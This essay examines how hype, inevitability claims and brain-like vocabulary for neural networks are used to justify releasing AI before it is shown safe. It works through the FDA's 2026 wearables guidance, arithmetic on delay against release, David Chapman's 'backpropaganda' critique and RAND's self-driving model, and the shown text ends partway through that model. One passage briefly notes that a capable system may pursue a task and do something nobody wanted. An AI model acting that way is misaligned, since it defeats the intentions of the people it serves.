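# Hype, inevitability and "backpropaganda": how rhetoric is used to justify deploying AI before it is adequately safe

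## How a claim about AI becomes a reason to deploy it

People who build, sell or govern artificial intelligence (AI) often argue for deploying a system before anyone has shown it to be adequately safe. Deploying a system means making it available for real use by the public, a company or a public body. A system is adequately safe when someone has shown that it meets a stated safety standard for that use, but people disagree about who should set the standard. Those in favor of going ahead give much the same reasons for each product. They say that the system will do great good, that waiting will lead to deaths or lose money, that somebody else will release one anyway, or that progress requires it. Critics call much of this hype. Defenders reply that some of it is true, and that a rule that keeps a useful tool from people also does harm.

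In January 2026 Marty Makary, head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, gave several of these reasons in a single television interview. He was announcing looser guidance for wearable health devices and for software that supports doctors' decisions. He said of tools that only provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He added that one inaccurate result was no reason to shut such a tool down. He would let buyers judge whether wearables measure accurately ("let's let the market decide"), provided the makers do not call the readings medical grade. He also said that the FDA needs to "adapt with the times" and presented the changes as good for innovation and investment, according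 to *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

The FDA's policy was more cautious than the rhetoric around it. The agency kept its oversight of software that substitutes for clinical judgment or influences time-critical care, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), and Makary made an exception to the looser approach for readings that might lead people to change their medicines. Still, companies can now sell more products without the agency reviewing them first, according to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the FDA issued the guidance without first asking for public comment.

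Makary's remarks compress an argument that usually runs like this:

1. The system will bring a benefit.
2. Delay is costly, because people go without the benefit in the meantime, or futile, because the system will arrive whatever the cautious do.
3. So those in charge should lower the safety requirements, postpone them until after release, or leave them to someone else.

In the FDA's case, the benefit was innovation. Makary used the lion as a metaphor for futility, and he left it to the market, and to doctors choosing among products, to judge accuracy.

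The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps alone. Someone also has to show that the benefit people lose by waiting is larger than the harm that waiting would prevent, and that the safety requirement is causing the delay, rather than, say, a product that doesn't work yet. The claim that people lose by waiting is also hard to reconcile with the claim that waiting is futile. If a technology will arrive just as soon whatever one firm does, the public loses nothing when that firm waits. A speaker can hold both claims only by saying who does lose, perhaps the firm or one country.

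### Hype

Hype enters at step one. It means claiming that a technology can do more, sooner or with more certainty, than the evidence supports. Because every forecast and most of science go beyond the evidence in some way, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, reserves the term for inappropriate exaggeration of a technology's benefits, or of the evidence for them, that obscures its risks or invites inferences the evidence does not warrant.

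Hype doesn't require a false statement. Intemann uses the term "implicit hype" for leaving out the context readers need to weigh a benefit. One of Intemann's examples is the press coverage of a 2016 trial of stem cells in stroke patients. The trial had eighteen patients and was designed to test safety, not whether the treatment worked. The *Washington Post* said so in its article, but the headline was about "stunned" researchers and a patient who could walk again. Six of the eighteen patients had serious adverse effects.

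On this account, whether an exaggeration is inappropriate depends on two value judgments. The first is about the audience. Experts reading a grant application can discount a researcher's exaggerated promises about a method, but patients and policymakers mostly can't. The second is about inductive risk, the risk of being wrong. The worse the consequences of error, the more evidence a speaker needs before making the claim. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several heads of government promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine based on small studies. The two early ones had fewer than forty patients each, and neither was a randomised controlled trial. The leaders may have meant to reassure people when no proven treatment existed, but lupus patients who depended on the drug ran short of it, and some COVID patients refused to join trials of other treatments.

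Intemann keeps a separate word, alarmism, for inappropriate exaggeration of risks, and judges it by the same two tests. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that a chemical in plastics, BPA, was damaging the eggs of her laboratory mice, and she warned the public on limited evidence. Industry called her an alarmist. Intemann's answer is that it depends on how much evidence one should want before worrying about babies' bottles. (Criti-hype, a term for warnings that take a technology's exaggerated claims as true and so spread them, belongs to the same family of problems.)

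The data scientist Savannah Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype more strictly, as any claim about performance or capability, or any description of a system, that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. For example, it is hype to say that a model understands language when researchers observed only a high score on a multiple-choice test. This definition is easier to apply than Intemann's because it requires no judgment about audiences or stakes. It also covers more claims, and can include ones that later turn out to be true. Some of the claims Thais listed as unsupported in 2024, such as that language models can reason, look much stronger at the end of 2026.

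Thais describes a route from hype to unsafe deployment that starts in the laboratory. Researchers test a system under tidier conditions than those of actual use, and report a benchmark score as though it measured a general ability. Funders want novelty quickly, which rewards people for playing down safety and reliability. Buyers, regulators and outside researchers then have to do the checking, often without the access they need. David Chapman raises a related worry with his term "backpropaganda", which refers to misleading ways of talking about neural networks that justify continuing with an unsafe technology.

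Two of Thais's cases are about public services. Outside auditors found that a widely used sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic missed most cases and raised many false alarms. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used a screening tool to choose which families to investigate for child mistreatment. Two years passed before anyone discovered that the reported performance figures were too high and that the tool made more errors about Black families. Both cases show that hospitals and officials relied on overstated performance. Thais infers that hype was the reason, which is plausible, but neither audit measured it. Thais also describes companies that advertise a system's predictive power and, when it does harm, say that they never intended it to make decisions without close human supervision. This repeats step three of the argument, because it leaves the safety requirement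 to the user.

### Three claims of inevitability

Step two often rests on an inevitability claim, the claim that people will build or adopt a technology no matter what anyone decides now. The term covers at least three different claims.

The simplest claim is a forecast that the technology will exist, or that most people will use it, by some date. Makary's lion is roughly this kind of claim. Prices, adoption figures and how fast earlier products spread are all evidence for or against a forecast, and many forecasts come true. But they are seldom about the particular release under discussion. A forecast that hospitals will use AI in 2030, for example, doesn't specify which systems they will use, for which patients, or after what tests.

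Another kind of claim is that restraint is pointless or dangerous because a rival will not hold back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. President Trump rejected the idea. He sees AI leadership as a contest with China, and he and his allies dismiss the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists competition, geopolitics and the US government's reluctance as the main obstacles.

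Executives who believed that nobody could alter the pace would have no reason to ask each other to alter it, so these three presumably think they could choose it together. But Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, which is no evidence that a single company could achieve much by stopping alone, and agreeing with his proposal is not the same as slowing down. Whether a claim about rivals is true depends on what the rivals expect of each other, which is why theorists build race models to study it. An agreement that both sides can check could make the claim false.

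The third claim is that people ought not to resist progress. This is a moral claim, though speakers often phrase it as a prediction, and "adapt with the times" could be either. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes "technological progress" as an idea so widely shared that it is part of ordinary vocabulary and shapes what people expect of new technologies. Adoption figures cannot confirm or refute a duty to go along with progress. Anyone who asserts that duty has to argue that releasing this system now is progress and that testing it first is resistance. Speakers can easily slide from one of these claims to another. A speaker who cannot defend the forecast can fall back on the duty, and the audience may not notice.

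### Technological determinism

Forecasts of this kind often draw on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Most historians of technology doubt this view because when they look closely at how a technology developed, they find people making choices. In *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that ideas of inevitability are "now considered laughable" among those who study the subject. He gives the example of household refrigerators, which run on electric motors rather than natural gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers chose decades ago.

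The refrigerator example may show less than Winner wanted. It concerns which kind of refrigerator succeeded, and a determinist could answer that homes were going to have refrigerators either way. That matters little for safety, though, because safety requirements are mostly about which version of a technology people get, when, and on what conditions, and the power companies were able to influence those things.

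Winner also argues that predictions of inevitability can be self-fulfilling, because people who think they cannot affect how schools or clinics use a technology stop trying. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the social scientist danah boyd (2024) finds the same determinism among critics of technology. The claim that social media will destroy democracy is as deterministic as the promise that it will connect the world. But boyd also thinks that a new technology, like a law, makes some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. On that view, a useful forecast gives probabilities that depend on what people do next, including whether they insist on a test.

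### How a promise becomes a requirement

Even if technologies have no such logic of their own, new ones often come to feel compulsory. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how predictions affect the people who hear them, and their explanation centres on an idea from Harro van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993). The thesis argues that promises turn into requirements, so that a statement about what might be possible becomes something people must do. Its three case studies are a research project at the chemicals company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race for high-definition television.

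Borup and Konrad describe a cycle that begins when someone offers a rather vague picture of a possible world. Others work out what the technology would have to do, and the resulting list of specific functions justifies a "protected space", with funding and a project that can continue although it has nothing to sell yet. Results come in, people revise the promise, and the cycle starts again. The gap between promise and result may narrow, or expectations may collapse. Early technologies depend on this cycle because investors must keep paying before anyone can point to the technology's usefulness. *A Sociology of Expectations* opens with the same point. One effect, as Joly and Le Renard (2021) put it, is a horizon of expectation on which the new technology "appears as a necessity".

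Suppose a company says that its AI could read chest scans as well as a specialist. A health ministry likes the idea and puts it into a five-year plan with a budget and a target date. When that date arrives, no one has shown that the system is safe, but managers at a hospital without it are asked why they are late instead of whether the evidence is good enough.

It is also hard to hold anyone to a promise of this kind. Nerlich (2017) points out that when these sociologists write of a technology's promise, "nobody 'makes' a promise" in the ordinary sense of giving their word, which they could then break. *Democracy versus innovation* (Pesch, 2019) lists the explanations promoters usually give when a technology disappoints: too little money, too much legislation, or a society that was not ready. Promoters who blame legislation can then use the failure as a further argument against the rules.

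None of van Lente's three cases is about AI or safety rules, and Pesch offers a critic's observation rather than a count. The conversion can also help safety, because a ministry that turns a promise into a list of specific functions could include a maximum error rate.

### Deploying against waiting: a worked example

Whether to release an AI tool now or later can depend heavily on the numbers. Suppose a company has a tool that would bring benefits worth 10 a month, in arbitrary units. If the company releases it today, there is a 10% chance of a harm of 1,000 in the same units. Six months of testing and repair would cut that chance to 2%.

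Waiting forgoes 6 × 10 = 60 of benefit. It reduces the expected harm from 100 to 20, which saves 80. So waiting wins, by 20. In general, waiting is better when

(reduction in the chance of harm) × (size of the harm) > (monthly benefit) × (months of delay).

If the company instead claims that the benefit is 20 a month, waiting six months appears to forgo 120 to save 80, so releasing today looks better. Any claimed benefit above about 13.3 a month would have the same effect. Hype about a benefit can therefore overturn a safety requirement even if nobody mentions safety. The same calculation also shows that delay can be a mistake. With the original benefit of 10 a month, nine months of testing would forgo 90 to save 80.

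People who disagree about AI often disagree about the size of the harm. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little. If the harm in the example is 1,000,000, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 10,000, or a thousand months of benefit. Almost any plausible delay would then be justified, provided it actually lowered the risk.

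Now suppose that, if the company waits, a competitor will with probability *q* immediately release an equally risky tool and expose the public to the same harm. Waiting then saves 80 only if the competitor also waits, so the expected saving is 80(1 − *q*). When *q* is above 0.25, the expected saving is less than 60, and it looks as though the company should release.

But the competitor's tool would also bring the benefit. If the two tools are equally good and a second one adds neither benefit nor harm, the public loses the 60 only when the competitor holds off, so the expected loss is 60(1 − *q*). This is smaller than 80(1 − *q*) whenever *q* is less than 1. If *q* is 1, the company's choice makes no difference to the public.

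| Situation | Benefit forgone by waiting | Harm avoided by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 60 | 80 | Wait |
| No rival, claimed benefit doubled | 120 | 80 | Release |
| Rival with *q* = 0.5, only the company's own benefit counted | 60 | 40 | Release |
| Rival with *q* = 0.5, the rival's benefit counted too | 30 | 40 | Wait |

One way to defend the argument from rivals is to count the gain as private. If the company holds back, it loses sales to a competitor even though the public loses nothing, and a government may feel the same way about losing a lead to another country. Avoiding such a loss can be a good reason for the company or the government to deploy, but it isn't a benefit to everyone.

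The other is to have a safer tool. Suppose the company's version has a 9% chance of causing harm today, compared with 10% for the competitor's, and customers would use it instead of the competitor's. If the competitor holds off, waiting is still better, now by 10 (it saves 70 and forgoes 60). If the competitor releases, waiting is worse by 10, because the public gets the riskier tool. Releasing is therefore better once *q* is above one half. This result depends on the safer tool replacing the other one. If both are on the market and each can cause its own harm, the public may face two risks.

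The arithmetic leaves out a lot, including what a company learns from early use and whether anyone could undo the harm. It also takes the probabilities as known, but the people with the best information about them are often the ones who want to release the system.

Those people usually have something to gain, and so do many of their opponents. Winner noted the lecture fees and book contracts that go to prophets of inevitability, and Trump's allies call the AI companies' own warnings self-serving. But a claim can serve a speaker's interest and still be true. A company that profits from an early release may be right that its tool is worth 20 a month. Its interest is a reason to check the figure in each case, but doesn't establish what the figure is. Makary may also be right that no agency could police every answer a chatbot gives. It would still be worth knowing how often the medical answers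 are wrong, how serious the errors are, and what it would take to find out before people rely on them.

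## Backpropaganda: David Chapman's critique of how neural networks are described

David Chapman has a PhD in artificial intelligence and did research in the field in the 1980s. His book *Better without AI* warns of "moderate apocalypses", disasters up to the scale of history's worst wars that could come from current or near-future AI without any malevolent robots. Its technical companion, *Gradient Dissent*, is about the defects of the technology itself and includes the chapter "Backpropaganda: Anti-Rational Neuro-Mythology". "Backpropaganda" is a pun on backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each adjustable number in a neural network should change to reduce the network's error.

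The notes to the audiobook version of the chapter, Chapman (2024), give the argument in three steps:

1. AI researchers get their results by trying out variations on their mechanisms, with no theory to guide them.
2. The systems they end up with can do amazing things, but they make a great many errors and are therefore unsafe.
3. People justify carrying on like this with a collection of misleading ways of talking about "neural networks".

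Only the last step is about language. The other two are technical claims that could be true even if everyone in the field spoke carefully. In the preceding chapter, Chapman (2024) makes the technical case much more strongly, calling neural networks "unfixably unreliable" and "inherently limited in capabilities". A reader can accept the complaint about language and reject those two judgments, or the other way round.

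Whether an error-prone program is unsafe also depends on what it is used for. A program that often gets song lyrics wrong is a nuisance, but the same error rate in a program that reads chest scans could kill people.

Chapman's fullest illustration of how a way of talking can excuse an unreliable technology is an invented conversation in an earlier essay, *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, on his site Meaningness. A sceptic asks a researcher why his work is promising, and he answers that neural networks work like human brains. The sceptic points out that nobody can explain why the networks work. The researcher replies that nobody can explain brains either, and they work. He adds that trying harder to find out is probably hopeless, because brains are holistic. When the sceptic mentions people who have analysed particular networks and found something rather dull going on inside, the researcher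 falls back on a theorem that neural networks can perform any computation. The sceptic says that his phone can too, and the researcher answers that phones aren't like brains.

Chapman allows that the invented dialogue may be a comic exaggeration. It illustrates how people use the same comparison both as a reason to expect the whole enterprise to succeed and as a reason not to worry when nobody can explain a particular result. Chapman says that everyone in the field knows the comparison is wrong, but that senior researchers often talk as if it were right.

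However, the conversation is about whether to fund research, and justifying a product's release takes more than a case for funding. Even a true comparison with the brain would do little to justify a release, because having a brain doesn't show that someone can do a particular job, which is why hospitals check surgeons' qualifications.

### One training step, worked by hand

The vocabulary is easier to judge alongside the arithmetic it describes. The smallest possible network is a single unit that multiplies its input by one adjustable number, called the weight. In this example, the weight starts at 2, and a programmer supplies the input 3 and wants the output to be 9.

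The unit outputs 2 × 3 = 6. The programmer measures the error as the square of the difference between output and target, (6 − 9)² = 9. The program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes:

2 × (output − target) × input = 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18.

The minus sign means that a slightly larger weight would give a smaller error. So the program nudges the weight upwards, with a step size of 0.01:

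new weight = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18.

The output is now 2.18 × 3 = 6.54, and the squared error has fallen from 9 to about 6.05. Every further step removes 18% of the remaining gap. After twenty steps the output is about 8.94 and the weight is close to 3.

The "back" in backpropagation refers to how the program works through a chain of units, from last to first. Suppose the unit passes its 6 to another unit, whose weight is 1, so the final output is still 6. The program starts at the end of the chain with 2 × (6 − 9) = −6. It multiplies this by the last unit's input, 6, to get the gradient for the last weight, −36. For the earlier weight, it carries the −6 back through the last weight (−6 × 1) and multiplies by the original input, 3, to get −18. Engineers train large language models with the same kind of calculation, using billions of weights and a simple non-linear function between the layers.

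The word "neural" comes from early attempts to model the brain. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts tried to describe the human nervous system by treating each brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Chapman thinks their model was reasonable biology for its time. Later researchers added features to it for computational reasons, most importantly backpropagation, while neuroscientists developed a far more complicated picture of real neurons. He considers backpropagation biologically implausible, but concedes that nobody can rule it out, since we mostly don't know how brains work. The worked step would give the same result whether or not brains use backpropagation, and even if the unit were called a multiplier.

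"Learns" is harder to dismiss. Stanford HAI's *What is Backpropagation?*, an explainer for the general public, defines the procedure as "how neural networks learn from mistakes by working backward through the network". This is a fair summary of the arithmetic, in which the mistake is the squared error of 9 and the learning is the change of 0.18 in the weight. But most readers will take "learn" to mean more. A child who sees that 3 should become 9 might guess that the rule is to triple the number, add six, or square it. The trained unit can only triple, so given 10 it will output 30, whether the programmer intended 30, 16 or 100. Its near-perfect score on the training example does not show whether tripling is the intended rule.

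Chapman calls the underlying habit premature formalisation. Researchers replace something messy in the real world, such as learning, with a neat mathematical problem, such as finding a function that fits some data. They use the same word for both and stop noticing that the two are different. Chapman argues that success at the mathematical problem may not mean success at the real one, though he doesn't object to fitting functions, which has many engineering uses.

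"Understands" adds nothing at this scale, because it describes no part of the calculation. That doesn't settle whether the word fits a large model, since a single brain cell presumably understands nothing either. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues that people who call these models "just autocomplete" confuse how engineers train a model with what a finished product can do. Once a company connects the model to search, other software and a record of its earlier results, the product can carry out long tasks, even though the model still only predicts the next piece of text in each call. So the worked step is good evidence of what "learning" means in a technical paper, but it reveals little about the limits of a system with billions of weights.

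### Borrowed words, from 1976 to 2026

Chapman's complaint is an old one. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) attacked his colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that assume what the programmer still has to show. He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

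McDermott wrote as an insider. According to the programmer Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, he admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed. He ended by saying that most AI workers were responsible people. He worried that the field would lose its credibility through sloppy thinking, and said little about the danger to the public, which is central to Chapman's version.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, brought the argument up to date in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She counts "neural" networks and machine "learning" among the wishful mnemonics, and adds the names of tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a widely used benchmark. When machines beat the human score on tests of this kind, a headline said that Microsoft's model had "outperformed humans in natural-language understanding". The test covered only a narrow version of that ability,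 and a program could sometimes score well by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions.

Mitchell considers the defence that these words are shorthand, and that the people who use them know it. IBM's scientists did not believe that their Watson system read medical texts the way a doctor does, though an IBM executive said that it could read all of the world's health-care texts in seconds. Mitchell replies that the public and the press don't share the scientists' background knowledge, and that shorthand can shape how even experts think without their noticing.

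The defence that these words are just technical terms is stronger than critics tend to allow, since physicists use "work" and "charge" in this way without harming anyone. But a hospital manager is far more likely to buy a product because of the word "understands" than because of the word "charge".

Chapman offers his own generation as the example of experts fooling themselves. Until about 1990, most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. He says the programs built labelled graphs, and "we called that 'knowledge'". The most spectacular demonstration of the period was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which in 1970 appeared to hold a sophisticated conversation in English. Chapman sees no dishonesty in it, but by 1986 Winograd believed that he had fooled himself and the field, and that the program's understanding was only apparent. This case is more telling than one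 of journalists being misled, because these researchers had written the code and knew exactly what was in it.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), the newest form of the complaint, adds a theory of why such words survive criticism. It observes that many AI terms have both a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one, and coins "glosslighting" for using such a term to evoke the everyday meaning while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one when someone objects. In ordinary speech, an "agent" has goals and may bear moral responsibility, but in a technical paper it can be a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the result and repeats until a condition is met. A company can advertise its product as an agent in the everyday sense and, if challenged, say it meant the technical one.

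The best example is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's title says that the method "elicits reasoning in large language models", but the text leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". Many more people will see only the title than will read the caveat.

The example most relevant to deployment is "alignment", the usual word for making an AI system pursue what people intend. In everyday use the word suggests moral harmony between machines and human values, but LaCroix and colleagues say developers measure it with narrow stand-ins, such as how well a model's answers match the preferences of human raters. They also point out that programmers used to call unintended behaviour a bug. "Misalignment" sounds less like something to fix before release and more like a condition to manage, and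 they connect the new word with a shift from debugging code before wide release to managing a system's behaviour afterwards. If they are right, the change of vocabulary has made it easier to postpone safety requirements until the product is in use. It is at least as plausible that the language followed the technology, since developers cannot find the faulty line in a trained network as they could in a hand-written program.

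LaCroix and colleagues say that glosslighting need not be intentional and that "strategic" can refer to foreseeable effects and to the incentives that reward ambiguity. This is sensible as sociology, since a phrase can mislead whatever its author meant, but it weakens the theory by making the charge very hard to answer. A speaker who sincerely uses "agent" in the technical sense, and says so, may still be glosslighting. LaCroix and colleagues also claim that such terms influence funding and regulation, based on examples and reasoning about incentives. This claim would be more convincing with a count of how often the same company uses the broad sense of a term to sell a product and the narrow sense to defend it.

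People have long used AI terms to help raise money. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a grant proposal for a summer workshop, and the linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces how people have used the idea since then to allocate resources. In a lecture that the podcast Voices of VR quotes, Bender distinguishes the metaphor that the brain is a computer, which neuroscientists use and debate, from the metaphor that the computer is a brain, which Bender regards as public relations.

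### When a network resembles a brain

Some comparisons of neural networks with brains are based on data. Neuroscientists show the same pictures to a person in a scanner and to an artificial network, and find that patterns of activity in the two correspond. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin find that researchers often reason, in effect, that if a model's activity correlates with human data, the model does what humans do, and that because this model's activity correlates, it does what humans do.

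They argue that the opening premise is backwards. If a model does what people do, its activity should correlate with human data. Concluding from the correlation that the model works like a person is affirming the consequent, a standard fallacy (if it rained, the street is wet, but a wet street may only mean that someone washed it).

They illustrate it with two clocks that look identical from the front, one run by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both tell the time, but opening the clockwork one doesn't reveal how the digital one works.

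Guest and Martin also notice that researchers apply the reasoning in only one direction. Changes that no human can see can make a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. If a match with human data shows that a network works like us, a gross mismatch ought to show that it doesn't. Instead, researchers tend to conclude that the network needs adjusting.

A match with brain scans is still some evidence that a network works like the brain. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a certain network does. A network that works like the brain would match the scans with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't would match with probability 0.6, because different mechanisms can produce similar results. Seeing a match then raises the 10% to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%, which is far too low to justify the claim "our network works like the brain."

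Guest and Martin criticize scientists who want to explain the brain, not companies that sell software, and they think artificial networks can be useful models. Their paper supports Chapman's criticism of the inference, but it is not evidence about whether anyone has released a product because of that inference.

### Chapman's remedy

Chapman wants people to do AI as science and as engineering, and he thinks current practice is mostly neither. He complains that a typical paper reports that a certain kind of system achieved a certain score on a certain task. This is a fact about one system rather than an experiment, because it tests no hypothesis. To learn why the score went up, researchers would have to vary the program and the task systematically and try quite different systems on the same problem. He compares the field with social psychology before its replication crisis, when researchers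 published surprising findings, seldom repeated one another's work and left out controls. Within a week of his essay, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt published a similar critique of machine learning research, with many detailed examples.

For Chapman, engineering means applying well-understood methods to well-understood problems, with explicit trade-offs among factors such as cost, durability and safety. Fluidity's *Do AI As Engineering Instead* (2024), the notes to another chapter of the audiobook, adds that enforcing engineering norms in AI could make systems considerably safer.

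Chapman (2024) argues that the understanding that matters most for safety is "run-time, task-relevant, and algorithmic". Run-time understanding covers what a network does when someone uses it, whereas most research looks at how it changes during training. Understanding is task-relevant if it explains how the network does the job its users care about. It is algorithmic if it describes a procedure that a person could follow, such as "look for fur texture, then for pointed ears", rather than listing a billion weights.

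Chapman offers image classifiers as proof that such understanding is possible. Analysis shows that these networks check, in parallel, for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns. Chapman had already suggested in 2016 that they probably used colour and texture in ways that amounted to cheating. A hospital that knew this about its scan-reading software would know to test it, for instance, on scans from a different machine, where the texture of the image changes but the disease does not.

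This proposal is practical, but it is in tension with some of his others. If people can find out how a network does its job, they may be able to repair it, in which case "unfixably" is too strong. Yet in *Fluidity*, the podcast that carries the audiobook, Chapman also calls for society to shut existing systems down and not hope that "they can somehow be made safe". He makes an exception for systems that specialise in particular technical tasks, which he thinks are probably feasible, useful and safe. He also recommends giving AI a bad public image, which is odd for a critic of propaganda but consistent if the bad publicity is accurate.

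Other critics would start by changing the words used to describe AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of describing AI in human terms, reports proposals to compare AI systems with tools, media or institutions instead of people. One group proposes renaming the "digital twin", a system that imitates a particular person, an "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind".

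Lin thinks that deflating slogans such as "stochastic parrots" mislead as badly as talk of budding minds once people detach them from their original arguments. Someone who believes that a model can only parrot its training data has little reason to test whether it can break into a computer. People can also use "it's only autocomplete" as an excuse for releasing a system, and it is perhaps a more reassuring excuse than "it works like a brain". Lin wants people to say which tasks a particular product can reliably do, with which tools and settings, and not to treat its fluency as evidence of beliefs or desires.

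### Are the technical claims right?

Other researchers share Chapman's view that neural networks are poorly understood. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that nobody could fully explain why they fail in situations that differ from their training data. One known cause is that they learn shortcuts, as they did in the language tests, and these shortcuts stop working when conditions change. In 2026 LaCroix and colleagues still described the workings of AI as impenetrable to most users and policymakers, and even to practitioners.

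Chapman's main charge is that neural networks make too many errors. Fewer errors wouldn't be enough to make them safe, because a system can also pursue a task with some skill and do something nobody wanted. Better accuracy would not prevent that and might make it worse.

"Inherently limited in capabilities" is harder to defend. The phrase is true of any finite device, but it is a poor guide to what a product built on a neural network can do. Lin credits language models with substantial competence at tasks, and objects to inflating one real feature of current systems into an account of everything such systems could become.

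Whether a network's unreliability can be fixed also depends on whether something else can check its output. In mathematics, for example, a separate program can check a proof step by step, so the network itself doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and a checker rejects every wrong one. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A doctor has no such program to reject wrong diagnoses. Chapman's charge of unreliability is therefore strongest where nobody can easily check the work.

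Researchers have also made some progress in looking inside the networks, which Chapman credits. The audiobook notes list work by Chris Olah and colleagues on the "circuits" inside an image classifier, and several papers on locating and editing the facts stored in language models. This work begins to provide the run-time understanding he wants, though in 2024 he still thought researchers had little of it.

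Safety also may not require a theory at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. Trials and long experience can stand in for an explanation when the patients resemble those in the trial and the drug stays the same. Neural networks are a harder case, because they can fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person, as with the panda, and because companies replace them every few months. Chapman is right that testing is less informative when the mechanism is unknown, but that doesn't make testing worthless, and a regulator who waited for a full theory might wait a very long time.

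### Does brain talk drive deployment?

Chapman's most distinctive claim is that misleading language keeps the technology going. History offers a rough test of this, because the comparison with the brain is much older than today's products. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a forerunner of today's networks, to one day walk, talk, make copies of itself and know that it existed. This was extreme hype, but by the early 1970s, as Mitchell recounts, a critical book and two damning government reviews had appeared, and funding fell sharply. Neural networks raised new hopes in the 1980s but disappointed people again because they did not scale up to complex problems.

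Other kinds of AI attracted funding without being called neural. In the 1980s, governments and companies invested heavily in "expert systems", which followed rules that human specialists had written down. In the 1990s, machine learning grew quickly using methods mostly from statistics, and its practitioners often wanted to distance themselves from AI. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

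Mitchell attributes the rise of neural networks after about 2010 to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. People had been comparing the networks to brains in much the same way for fifty years, so that comparison can't by itself explain why deployment took off when it did. Results, and the money they bring in, explain it better. Chapman himself often points to money. In his audiobook notes he says that most funding for AI research comes from the advertising industry, which may mainly want to improve its corporate image. If so, AI would have had rich backers whatever people called it.

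Words like "neural" may have little to do with whether companies release AI systems, but they could still affect what buyers ask before they accept one. Lin cites nationally representative surveys in which the metaphors people use for AI were related to how far they trusted and adopted it, and experiments in which human-like cues in an interface changed users' judgments of accuracy and risk. These findings make it more plausible that such words make people less cautious, though they don't show that a hospital or ministry has skipped a test because of the word "neural".

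A salesman could say that a chest-scan network has learned to recognise pneumonia, or that engineers adjusted its weights until its outputs matched the labels on 100,000 scans from three hospitals. Both descriptions are true of the same product, but only the second is likely to make the buyer ask which hospitals the scans came from, who wrote the labels, and how well the software works on scans from elsewhere.

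## Self-driving cars: the argument that waiting costs lives

Road deaths are the best case for the cost-of-delay argument, which holds that waiting for more safety gives up benefits that outweigh the harm avoided. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Human error contributes to over 90% of crashes, and a computer never gets drunk or tired. Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, warned that year against waiting for perfect cars. He asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?", according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

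Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the nonprofit research organisation RAND, tried to answer him in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy of letting people buy self-driving cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

### RAND's model of early and late release

The model calculates the number of road deaths each year with and without self-driving cars, using assumptions the user chooses. These are how fast total driving grows, how safe ordinary cars become, when self-driving cars arrive, how quickly they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in the technical documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or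 improve, so the user has to guess.

RAND illustrates the comparison with two scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when sales begin | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
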